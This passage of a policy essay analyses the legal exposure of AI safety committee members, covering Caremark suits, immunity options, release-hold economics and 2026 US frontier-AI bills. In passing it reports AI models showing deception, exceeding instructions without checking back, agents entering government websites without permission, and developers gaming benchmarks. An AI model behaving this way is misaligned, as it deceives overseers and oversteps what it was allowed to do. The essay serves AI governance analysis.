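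According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and managers had not passed on alarming test results. The company answered that its staff followed food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The justices found this insufficient because it did not mean that the board itself was monitoring food safety. Directors have to "try", in the wording quoted by Hunton's *Board Oversight*, to create a reasonable board-level monitoring system, particularly for risks critical to the business.

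*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) followed the same reasoning after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Zurn noted that none of the board's five committees was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee, which handled risk in general, allegedly never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until regulators grounded it. Zurn let the shareholders pursue claims that the directors had no system for overseeing safety and that they ignored a red flag, the first crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the shareholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers itself.

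Both rulings decided only that the claims could go ahead. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021), minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers (Carrier Management, 2021). The settlement was little more than 1% of what the crashes had cost the company.

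Investors in Blue Bell's operating subsidiary brought a separate suit, which settled in July 2020 for just over $60 million, including $9 million in lawyers' fees (Montgomery 2020, *$60M Blue Bell Listeria Settlement Gets Chancery Court Nod*). According to Cook (2025), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the parent company funded the settlement. In the same opinion, he refused to let the directors use it to end Marchand's case, an argument nobody had raised for about five years.

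Marchand's case went to trial in February 2026. It was the first Caremark claim to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). An executive testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further tests and sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). Directors replied that they had met more often than most boards and had had access to important safety information. The plaintiff puts the company's losses at $346 million, according to KWHI's *JUDGE CHALLENGES BLUE BELL’S DEFENSE IN SHAREHOLDER LAWSUIT* (2026).

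Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable because bad faith is hard to prove. But in August, Vice Chancellor Cook said he saw "extraordinary tension in the evidence" on whether managers knew that poor hygiene readings might indicate dangerous bacteria. He does not appear to have ruled by early November.

Blue Bell's directors have more at stake than Boeing's did. They went to trial without directors' insurance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026). In 2022, a federal judge in Texas ruled that the company's general liability insurers did not have to cover the suit (Food Safety News' *Blue Bell’s insurance carriers do not have to pay*, 2022). That ruling concerned the policies' wording and the lawsuit's accusations, and did not establish that the directors were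 liable.

### What Caremark means for a safety committee

A frontier developer's most serious safety risk is what its models can do, so a board with no system for monitoring that risk would be in much the same position as Boeing's. A committee that meets regularly and reads the test results is good evidence against a claim that no system existed. But its written objections are also red flags. If the full board overrides an objection and the model then causes the harm the committee described, the directors cannot claim they were unaware of the risk. Even a committee with only advisory power can use this threat of liability to make a cautious board hesitate.

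If a criminal had misused the model, directors could defend themselves by citing a 2026 case about the investment firm B. Riley. According to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026), the Court of Chancery explained in that case that oversight duties concern a company's internal compliance, not misconduct by third parties. This defense would be much weaker if the developer had also broken its own safety framework, because following the framework is a matter of internal compliance and, in California, a legal duty.

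Caremark suits are also slow. Blue Bell's directors were still waiting for a judgment 11 years after the outbreak, so the threat of such a suit does little to offset the pressure of a launch date next week.

### Blocking a profitable launch

A shareholder who sued a committee member for delaying a release would first have to overcome the business judgment rule. A Delaware court presumes that directors without a conflict of interest made an informed decision in good faith, and won't overrule them if the decision had any rational purpose. In April 2026 Vice Chancellor Laster applied the rule to the supermarket chain Market Basket, whose board had dismissed its popular chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. It was enough that the directors had "rationally concluded" that Demoulas threatened the company (quoted in *Attorneys reflect on Delaware court’s backing of Market Basket CEO firing*, 2026).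 Demoulas had to prove that most of them had acted in bad faith, and CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* (2026) reports that he failed.

Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its staff or experts chosen with reasonable care. In a dispute over the sale of the drug company DAVA, the Court of Chancery ruled for the directors without a trial because they had reasonably relied on advice. A safety committee can rely on its testers in the same way if the subject is within the testers' expertise and the members have no reason to doubt them.

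A member who made a careless mistake would usually owe no damages. A company's charter can remove directors' liability for damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, and most large companies have such a clause. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing breaches of the law. Directors can be personally liable under Caremark claims because these allege disloyalty, as Mayer Brown (2019) explains. The clause covers only directors and certain senior officers, so a staff scientist or outside expert on the committee would need protection from a contract or a statute.

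The company can pay a member's legal costs. If an outsider sues, it can also pay the damages, provided the member acted in good faith. If someone sues on the company's behalf, the company generally cannot pay the damages, because it would be paying itself. Insurance can cover those damages, which is why Boeing's insurers paid and why the lack of insurance matters so much to Blue Bell's directors.

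Insurance may also embolden directors to defy a veto. Illumina's shareholders allege that its directors bought extra cover for themselves before closing the Grail merger, and gave up cover that would have protected the company (Cohen Milstein's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, 2024). These are only allegations, but they illustrate a difference in legal risk. Directors who knowingly defied a statutory veto would face much more risk than the committee member who cast it, because they would be breaking the law, and neither the business judgment rule nor a charter clause protects that.

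So a shareholder would almost certainly lose against a member who delayed a release in good faith. But if the member had a large stake in a rival developer, the court would examine the decision far more closely because of the conflict of interest. A member at an ordinary company would also be at greater risk if they wrote that shareholders' interests don't matter. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defence at the classified advertising site Craigslist, partly because its founders had defended a public-service culture without connecting it to value for shareholders. An objection based on lawsuits, lost trust or future regulation would avoid that problem, because those risks affect shareholder value.

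Committee members have more freedom at public benefit corporations, which include Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company. Directors of these companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. An informed director with no conflict of interest satisfies that duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve the decision. Shareholders generally need at least 2% of the shares to sue over this balancing. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

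The same law does little to deter a reckless approval. It gives the public no right to sue over how directors balance competing interests, so a person injured by a model could not sue the member who approved it for neglecting the company's public mission. OpenAI's directors are under a stricter rule that requires them to disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety matters, but a victim could not easily enforce that rule either.

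### Suits against ethics board members

In *Robertson v. McGee*, participants in a University of Oklahoma trial of a melanoma vaccine sued the individual members of the ethics board that had approved it, along with the lead researcher and others. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the federal research rules did not give participants a right to sue. Any remaining claims would have to be brought under state law.

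In *Looney v. Moore*, families in Alabama sued board members and others over a study of oxygen levels in premature babies. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2018 because they could not prove that the study, rather than prematurity, had caused the babies' injuries. Neither this ruling nor the earlier one made a board member pay damages, but settlements are often confidential, and two cases are too few to show how often members have paid.

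Ethics boards' veto power has also led to a suit by a researcher, a psychiatrist whose work the University of Minnesota's board had restricted. He sued the university, and in 1994 a federal judge refused to order it to let him continue.

Victims of an AI release would usually find causation even harder to prove than the Alabama families did. A criminal might have found the same instructions elsewhere, and the committee's vote would be several steps removed from the crime. Even a failed lawsuit can leave a committee member with large legal fees and years of worry.

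Congress dealt with this problem for hospitals in the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. Doctors who review a colleague's competence can be reluctant to restrict a dangerous one, because the colleague may sue. The Act protects reviewers from most claims for damages if they:

- reasonably believed that they were acting to improve care;
- made a reasonable effort to find out the facts;
- gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing;
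- reasonably believed that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. But reviewers may not get this protection until after a jury has ruled against them. Lawrence Poliner, a Dallas cardiologist, won more than $360 million from a jury after a hospital restricted his work in 1998. The trial judge cut the award, and in 2008 an appeals court reversed it entirely because the Act protected the reviewers.

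### One vote, two members

In the running example, a specialist took five days to bypass the company's twice-repaired safeguard against biological weapons. Two directors on the committee, Reyes and Lind, have read the same report. Reyes votes to approve the release because few people have the specialist's skills. Lind votes against it because the specialist could teach others the method.

Each committee decision should have a file that a judge could understand years later. In the Boeing case, the court found it reasonable to infer that information that would have helped the directors did not exist if it was missing from the company's documents, according to Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021).

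| Subject | Reyes, who approves | Lind, who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The full risk report, and the testers' answers to questions about the attack | The same report, and what the attack extracted from the model |
| Expert advice | An independent estimate of how many people could repeat the attack | An independent view of how easily the method could spread |
| Reasons | Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Why it is not, and what repair would change the vote |
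| Alternatives | Monitoring, and the events that would trigger withdrawal | A limited release to vetted customers, and the cost of delay |
| Conflicts | No bonus or other payment that depends on the launch | No investment in a rival |
| Follow-up | A date for checking real-world use | A date for reconsidering the release |

Suppose the third member sides with Reyes, and a buyer of the model uses it to prepare an attack. Customers leave and a shareholder sues. Reyes made a bad prediction but looked into the question and relied on a suitable expert, so the claim should fail. The claim would be much stronger if Reyes had emailed a colleague that the model was plainly unsafe but the chief executive needed the launch. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the Court of Chancery stopped a transaction after shareholders showed a reasonable chance of proving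 that a special committee had acted to appease the company's founders. That case concerned an injunction rather than damages, but it is still a warning to any member who signs to please management.

If the third member sides with Lind instead, the launch is delayed and a shareholder sues, claiming $400 million in lost sales. Lind should win the suit early. The more likely penalty is that the board does not nominate Lind again.

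Invented figures can illustrate how the two risks compare. If Lind's seat pays $300,000 a year and a refusal adds a 20% chance of losing it, the expected cost to Lind is $60,000 in one year alone. If approval carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an uninsured $5 million judgment against Reyes, the expected cost to Reyes is $500. People fear ruin more than its expected cost would justify, but for most members the pressure to approve would still outweigh the fear of a lawsuit.

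### Three choices for lawmakers

**Full immunity** would stop anyone from suing a member over a vote. It would make recruitment easier, particularly among outside scientists who lack a director's protections. But members who refuse a release in good faith already face little legal risk, so immunity would mostly benefit those who approve one, which would tilt the vote towards release. It would also protect a member who never opened the risk report or who blocked a launch to help a rival.

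**Immunity for good-faith decisions** would treat both votes alike. It would change little for directors. Texas already has a partial version for company directors in general, a statutory presumption of good faith that a plaintiff can overcome only by showing fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. On safety committees, the rule would mainly protect staff, outside experts and any member sued by a victim. The law should require a reasonable effort to find out the facts, as the hospital statute does, so that a sincere but lazy member does not qualify. It should also require judges to decide on immunity before trial, so that members do not have to wait ten years as Poliner's reviewers did.

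**Liability for reckless approval** would make members pay if they knew of a serious risk and approved the release without a good reason. This would tilt the vote towards refusal, which could offset some of the pressure from management. Experience with research ethics boards suggests it could also make members keep demanding tests for models that are probably safe. Good candidates might refuse to serve, especially if the law barred insurance. "Reckless" is also hard to define for a frontier model, because a competent committee will know of some serious risk at almost every launch.

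Good-faith immunity is the best default, with a narrow exception for reckless approval. A member would lose immunity only if they approved a release without reading the risk report, or if a required safety test had failed and they approved the release without giving a written reason for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. A judge could check both from the committee's records. The law could cap damages at, say, three years of the member's fees, and bar the company and its insurers from paying them. For a member paid $300,000 a year, the cap would be $900,000, which is enough to make them read the report but not so much that only very rich or careless people would take the job.

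## The model releases of 2026: one company's hold or a delay for all

Even committee members who don't have to fear a lawsuit must answer management's best argument for launching on time, that a rival will take the customers. This argument is strongest when a hold binds only one company. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each chose to hold back a model, the US government restricted models one company at a time, and members of Congress proposed rules for every frontier developer.

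### What it costs to wait

Suppose a company finds a dangerous flaw in a finished model and needs 30 days to repair it. Waiting costs $5 million a day in lost sales, or $150 million in total. If a rival ships a similar model in the meantime, the company loses customers worth another $300 million. If the company ships with the flaw, it expects lawsuits, refunds and lost business to cost it $400 million.

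If the company alone delays its model, it loses $450 million, so releasing the model costs less. If the law makes every company wait, the rival takes nothing from it and the loss falls to $150 million, so the company would rather wait, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

The rival may have a flaw too. If it faces the same costs, and a company that ships alone gains the $300 million that the other loses, the results in millions of dollars are:

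| | Rival waits | Rival ships |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Company −150, rival −150 | Company −450, rival −100 |
| Company ships | Company −100, rival −450 | Company −400, rival −400 |

The company is $50 million better off if it ships, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both ship and lose $400 million each. If both had waited, each would have lost only $150 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise. A promise could work if a company that shipped alone gained less than $250 million, because then neither would want to ship while the other waited.

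The result also depends on how much the company expects to pay for harm. If it expected to pay more than $450 million, it would wait even if no other company did. If it expected to pay less than $150 million, it would oppose a hold for everyone. The lower figure is realistic because victims of a frontier model would struggle to recover any damages. Khan argues that liability for severe harms would give the other duties in OpenAI's June blueprint real consequences, but OpenAI stated it only as a general principle. A legislature could combine liability with a common delay, since liability makes releasing a model more expensive and a common delay reduces what a company loses by waiting.

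Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a more general version of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system causes a disaster is one minus its safety level. Teams prefer to win, but they also place some value on a rival winning safely. The more hostile they are to one another, the less they value that outcome.

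"Racing to the Precipice" found that more teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, it also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how much safety it has to give up to win.

Under their scoring rule, a law that set one safety level for every team would lower every score by the same amount, so the most capable team would still win, but with a safer system. Their race happens once and has a single winner, whereas AI companies launch new models every few months and a company that loses one round can win the next. The pressure on any one launch should therefore be weaker than in their model. Their finding about information is a reason to send detailed capability results to a regulator before launch instead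 of publishing them for rivals to read.

### Two models held back by choice

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because of what Bullock calls the model's "unprecedented cyber capabilities". No regulator or court had ordered it to restrict access. Under the company's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions. About two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 to the public.

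The hold probably cost much less than the one in the invented example. If Mythos's skills were unprecedented, no rival had a comparable model to sell, so the equivalent of the example's $300 million loss would have been close to zero. That advantage lasted less than three months, because by late June OpenAI had a model ready that a source described to Axios as having "Mythos-like" capability.

Holding back Mythos may also have made a rule for all companies more likely. Bullock says a remarkable shift in the policy debate began with the April announcement, after the White House had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI.

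On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, adds that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

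The Associated Press called OpenAI's decision a delay, while Ray called it a cancellation. Events support Ray's description, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's restraint did not stop Meta and Anthropic from launching new flagship models that autumn.

OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The company does not appear to have said who made the final decision or whether the board's Safety and Security Committee took part. If the researchers' doubts were enough to stop a launch that was only a few weeks away, that is better evidence of restraint than anything in OpenAI's framework.

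The case is still a weak test of release-date pressure, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier and already had a new flagship on sale. Much of the pressure on the company was to look careful. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without permission. AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

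By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra itself, even though Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that it was much harder to monitor than earlier models and that OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". Two decisions can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the company's incentives, since it gives up less by withholding an update than by withholding a flagship model.

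### Delays at the government's request

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security in June 2026. It directed several agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Officials had argued for weeks about how strict and how compulsory the scheme should be. The order's preview period was reportedly 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. A voluntary preview leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place, because a company that accepts it has to wait while rivals can decline and release their models.

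Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed to a staged release, though Sam Altman told employees it was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

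OpenAI officially received only a request, but it came within weeks of the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than advice. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, calls the two interventions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

Critics objected more to how officials imposed the delays than to delay itself. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Officials also treated the two companies differently. Anthropic got a binding order after its launch, with almost no warning, while OpenAI got a request before its launch and could still serve some customers. The government does not appear to have published a test that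 either model had to pass.

The government's defenders can answer the charge of uneven treatment. Axios's source said officials intervened because of GPT-5.6's capability and would do the same with any model as capable. OpenAI had also shown the model to the White House in advance, which allowed a gentler approach. Because the request came before launch, customers avoided the disruption that followed the withdrawal of Fable 5.

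This is a good argument for intervening, but not for intervening without written rules. Developers cannot build to an unwritten standard, and each has a strong incentive to lobby for lighter treatment than its rivals get.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in pledging to do so, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 29 September, leading executives signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with Trump, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month. The measures were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month.

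Voluntary accords also have a legal weakness, because competitors that agree on when to launch risk breaking antitrust law. Informal White House approval does not exempt them, though a statute could.

### Clauses that let a company follow its rival

Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei rejected the idea and said the company could pace itself without harming itself. Jasmine Sun reported this in The New York Times, as quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

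OpenAI addressed the same worry with a rule in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

When two companies both have the clause, the requirement to stay more protective limits the damage, because neither can drop its safeguards below the other's. But both can still lower them to just above those of the least careful developer with a comparable model. If that developer sold its model with two layers of safeguards, a company that had promised nine could drop to three without breaking its promise.

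The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it looks, because once one dangerous model is on sale, each further one probably adds less danger than the one before. Five developers could each truthfully say that their own release added little risk, even if the five releases together added a lot. Axios reported in June that, according to two security evaluations, Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those systems lack comparable safeguards, OpenAI could argue that the clause applies to hacking capabilities, though it does not appear to have used the clause.

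The clause has some merit. If a rival's unsafe model is available, a company that withholds a safer one may send its customers to the more dangerous product. This argument works only if the company's model is safer, and under OpenAI's framework the company's own leadership decides whether it is.

Anthropic's current policy contains a looser version of the same reservation, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. This arrangement is better than OpenAI's because some of the people who must approve the report do not run the business.

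One company's pledge may not last under competition. According to ARI, all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their own safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented it. A law could let companies keep competitor clauses in their voluntary policies but not accept those clauses as grounds for overriding a committee's hold. If a rival has shipped an unsafe model, the regulator should act against that model.

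### Three federal bills

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in which companies would have to delay their releases.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
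|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Rep. Trahan |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What can stop a release | No release without approval | Failure to meet federal standards, or a block by the Commerce Secretary | An order against a dangerous model |
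| Who waits | Every covered model | Every covered model | Only a model under an order |

MONITOR, the licensing law Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, requires every company to get approval, so no company loses customers merely because it asked for approval and a rival did not. A licensing office can still favour one company by processing its application faster, which is a reason to give the office a deadline.

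Of the three bills, SAFE AI goes furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. CAISI, the government's AI evaluation centre, could also require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would raise the $400 million figure in the invented example. It is the only bill with sponsors from both parties.

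The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, routine testing would begin in mid-2028, several generations of models later.

FRONTIER relies on orders against particular models. Under the July version, which Trahan has since revised, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two stages:

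1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
2. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

Together the two could stop a model for 135 days before any renewal. The order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must justify the order if the developer asks for a hearing. This is a well-designed hold. The maximum penalty of $10 million per violation per day is only about 5% of Anthropic's recent daily revenue, but wilful violations would also be a crime.

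Such an order binds only one developer and does not restrict its rival. The Secretary could issue a second order against a rival's model with the same flaw, but only after making a separate finding about that model. FRONTIER therefore addresses a committee's lack of legal backing better than it addresses the race between developers.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a company deploys a model that warrants a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and gives the release of model weights as an example. A company that published the weights of a model already on sale would therefore have to publish a new transparency report, but could do so on the same day.

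None of the three bills appears to give a developer's internal safety committee any power. The July FRONTIER text comes closest. It requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how the company decides on deployment and internal use, and to include "internal governance practices". California's SB 53 already requires much the same, and a company can comply with both without having a committee.

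Under FRONTIER, an independent verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Congress could give the chair of a safety committee the same duty, so that the committee's objection would reach the Secretary, who has the power to stop the release.

States may act sooner than Congress. In November a report commissioned by California's governor recommended giving the state power to issue emergency shutdown orders, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on it with the legislature from January. The July FRONTIER bill would have barred states from imposing their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, but none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

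### Objections to making everyone wait

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned after the June interventions that the United States was departing "at our peril" from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. An American law can bind a Chinese company that sells its model in the United States, but it cannot stop that company from launching elsewhere or publishing weights that Americans then download. Axios reported that use of Chinese open models had surged, mainly because customers wanted to save money.

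The objection is serious, but a common delay can still be worthwhile even if some customers move to developers outside the law. In the invented example, the company prefers to wait as long as the total cost stays below $400 million. The delay itself costs $150 million, so the company would still prefer to wait if those developers took less than $250 million of the $300 million in customers.

A foreign model could also weaken the case for a hold, because delaying an American model prevents less harm if anyone can already download a foreign one with the same dangerous skill. The effect depends on the skill and on how easily people can use the foreign model, so a regulator should have to consider each type of danger separately. For example, two models with equal scores on hacking tests might not be equally useful to someone making a biological weapon.

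Delay also keeps useful tools from people who defend computer systems. To avoid this, a company can let vetted defenders use the model during the hold, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The GPT-5.6 release shows that this creates a risk of favouritism, because the government approved the partners and early access to a frontier model is valuable. A law should therefore set the criteria for access in advance and let any organisation that meets them apply.

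The most persuasive objection is that a fixed delay treats safe and unsafe models alike. Suppose companies have ten models ready in a year and one of them has the dangerous flaw. Holding all ten for 30 days costs $1.5 billion in lost sales and saves the flawed model's developer $400 million. The delay therefore costs more than it saves unless the flaw would do more than $1.1 billion of harm to everyone else.

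Tests could separate safe models from unsafe ones, but a company that knows the tests can prepare for them. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that developers could try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. A safety committee is harder to game because it is already inside the company and can ask new questions.

### A short wait for all, with an extension for a flawed model

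A law could combine the two approaches. Every developer would wait seven days after sending its final test results to its safety committee and the regulator. The committee could then extend the wait for a model that failed, under the limits proposed earlier for a 30-day hold.

Holding the same ten models for seven days costs $350 million. Extending the hold on the flawed model to 30 days adds $115 million, for a total of $465 million, which is less than a third of the cost of holding all ten for a month. The delay is worthwhile if the flaw would do more than $65 million of harm to others. The real cost might be lower, because a company that knew about the seven-day hold could use the time to prepare its launch.

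The common wait doesn't remove the conflict between the committee and management. After seven days, the company with the flawed model faces 23 more days of lost sales, worth $115 million, and could still lose $300 million to its rival. Shipping then would save it $15 million, compared with $50 million if it had to wait the full 30 days alone. If the rival gained customers steadily, so that the company lost only $230 million to it over the 23 days, management would prefer to wait. A short delay for all can therefore bring management close to agreeing with the committee, but the committee's power has to be binding for the cases in which management still disagrees.

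Companies with lenient committees would also have an advantage, because their models would always go on sale after a week. The approvals that committees would file with the regulator, as proposed earlier, would help expose this leniency. An independent verification organisation should also be able to extend the hold if the committee does not.

The regulator also needs the power to extend a hold to any rival model with the same flaw. Anthropic complained in June that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and such a rule would have required the government to check that claim. The regulator would have to keep the details of an attack secret from the companies, since details of one company's failed test could help users of another company's model cause harm.

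In the running example, the committee confirms its hold on 27 May, 12 days before the rival's launch. The regulator can use that time to have testers try the same attack on the rival's safeguard against biological weapons. If the attack works, both releases are delayed. If it fails, the rival launches on 8 June and wins customers because its safeguard was better.
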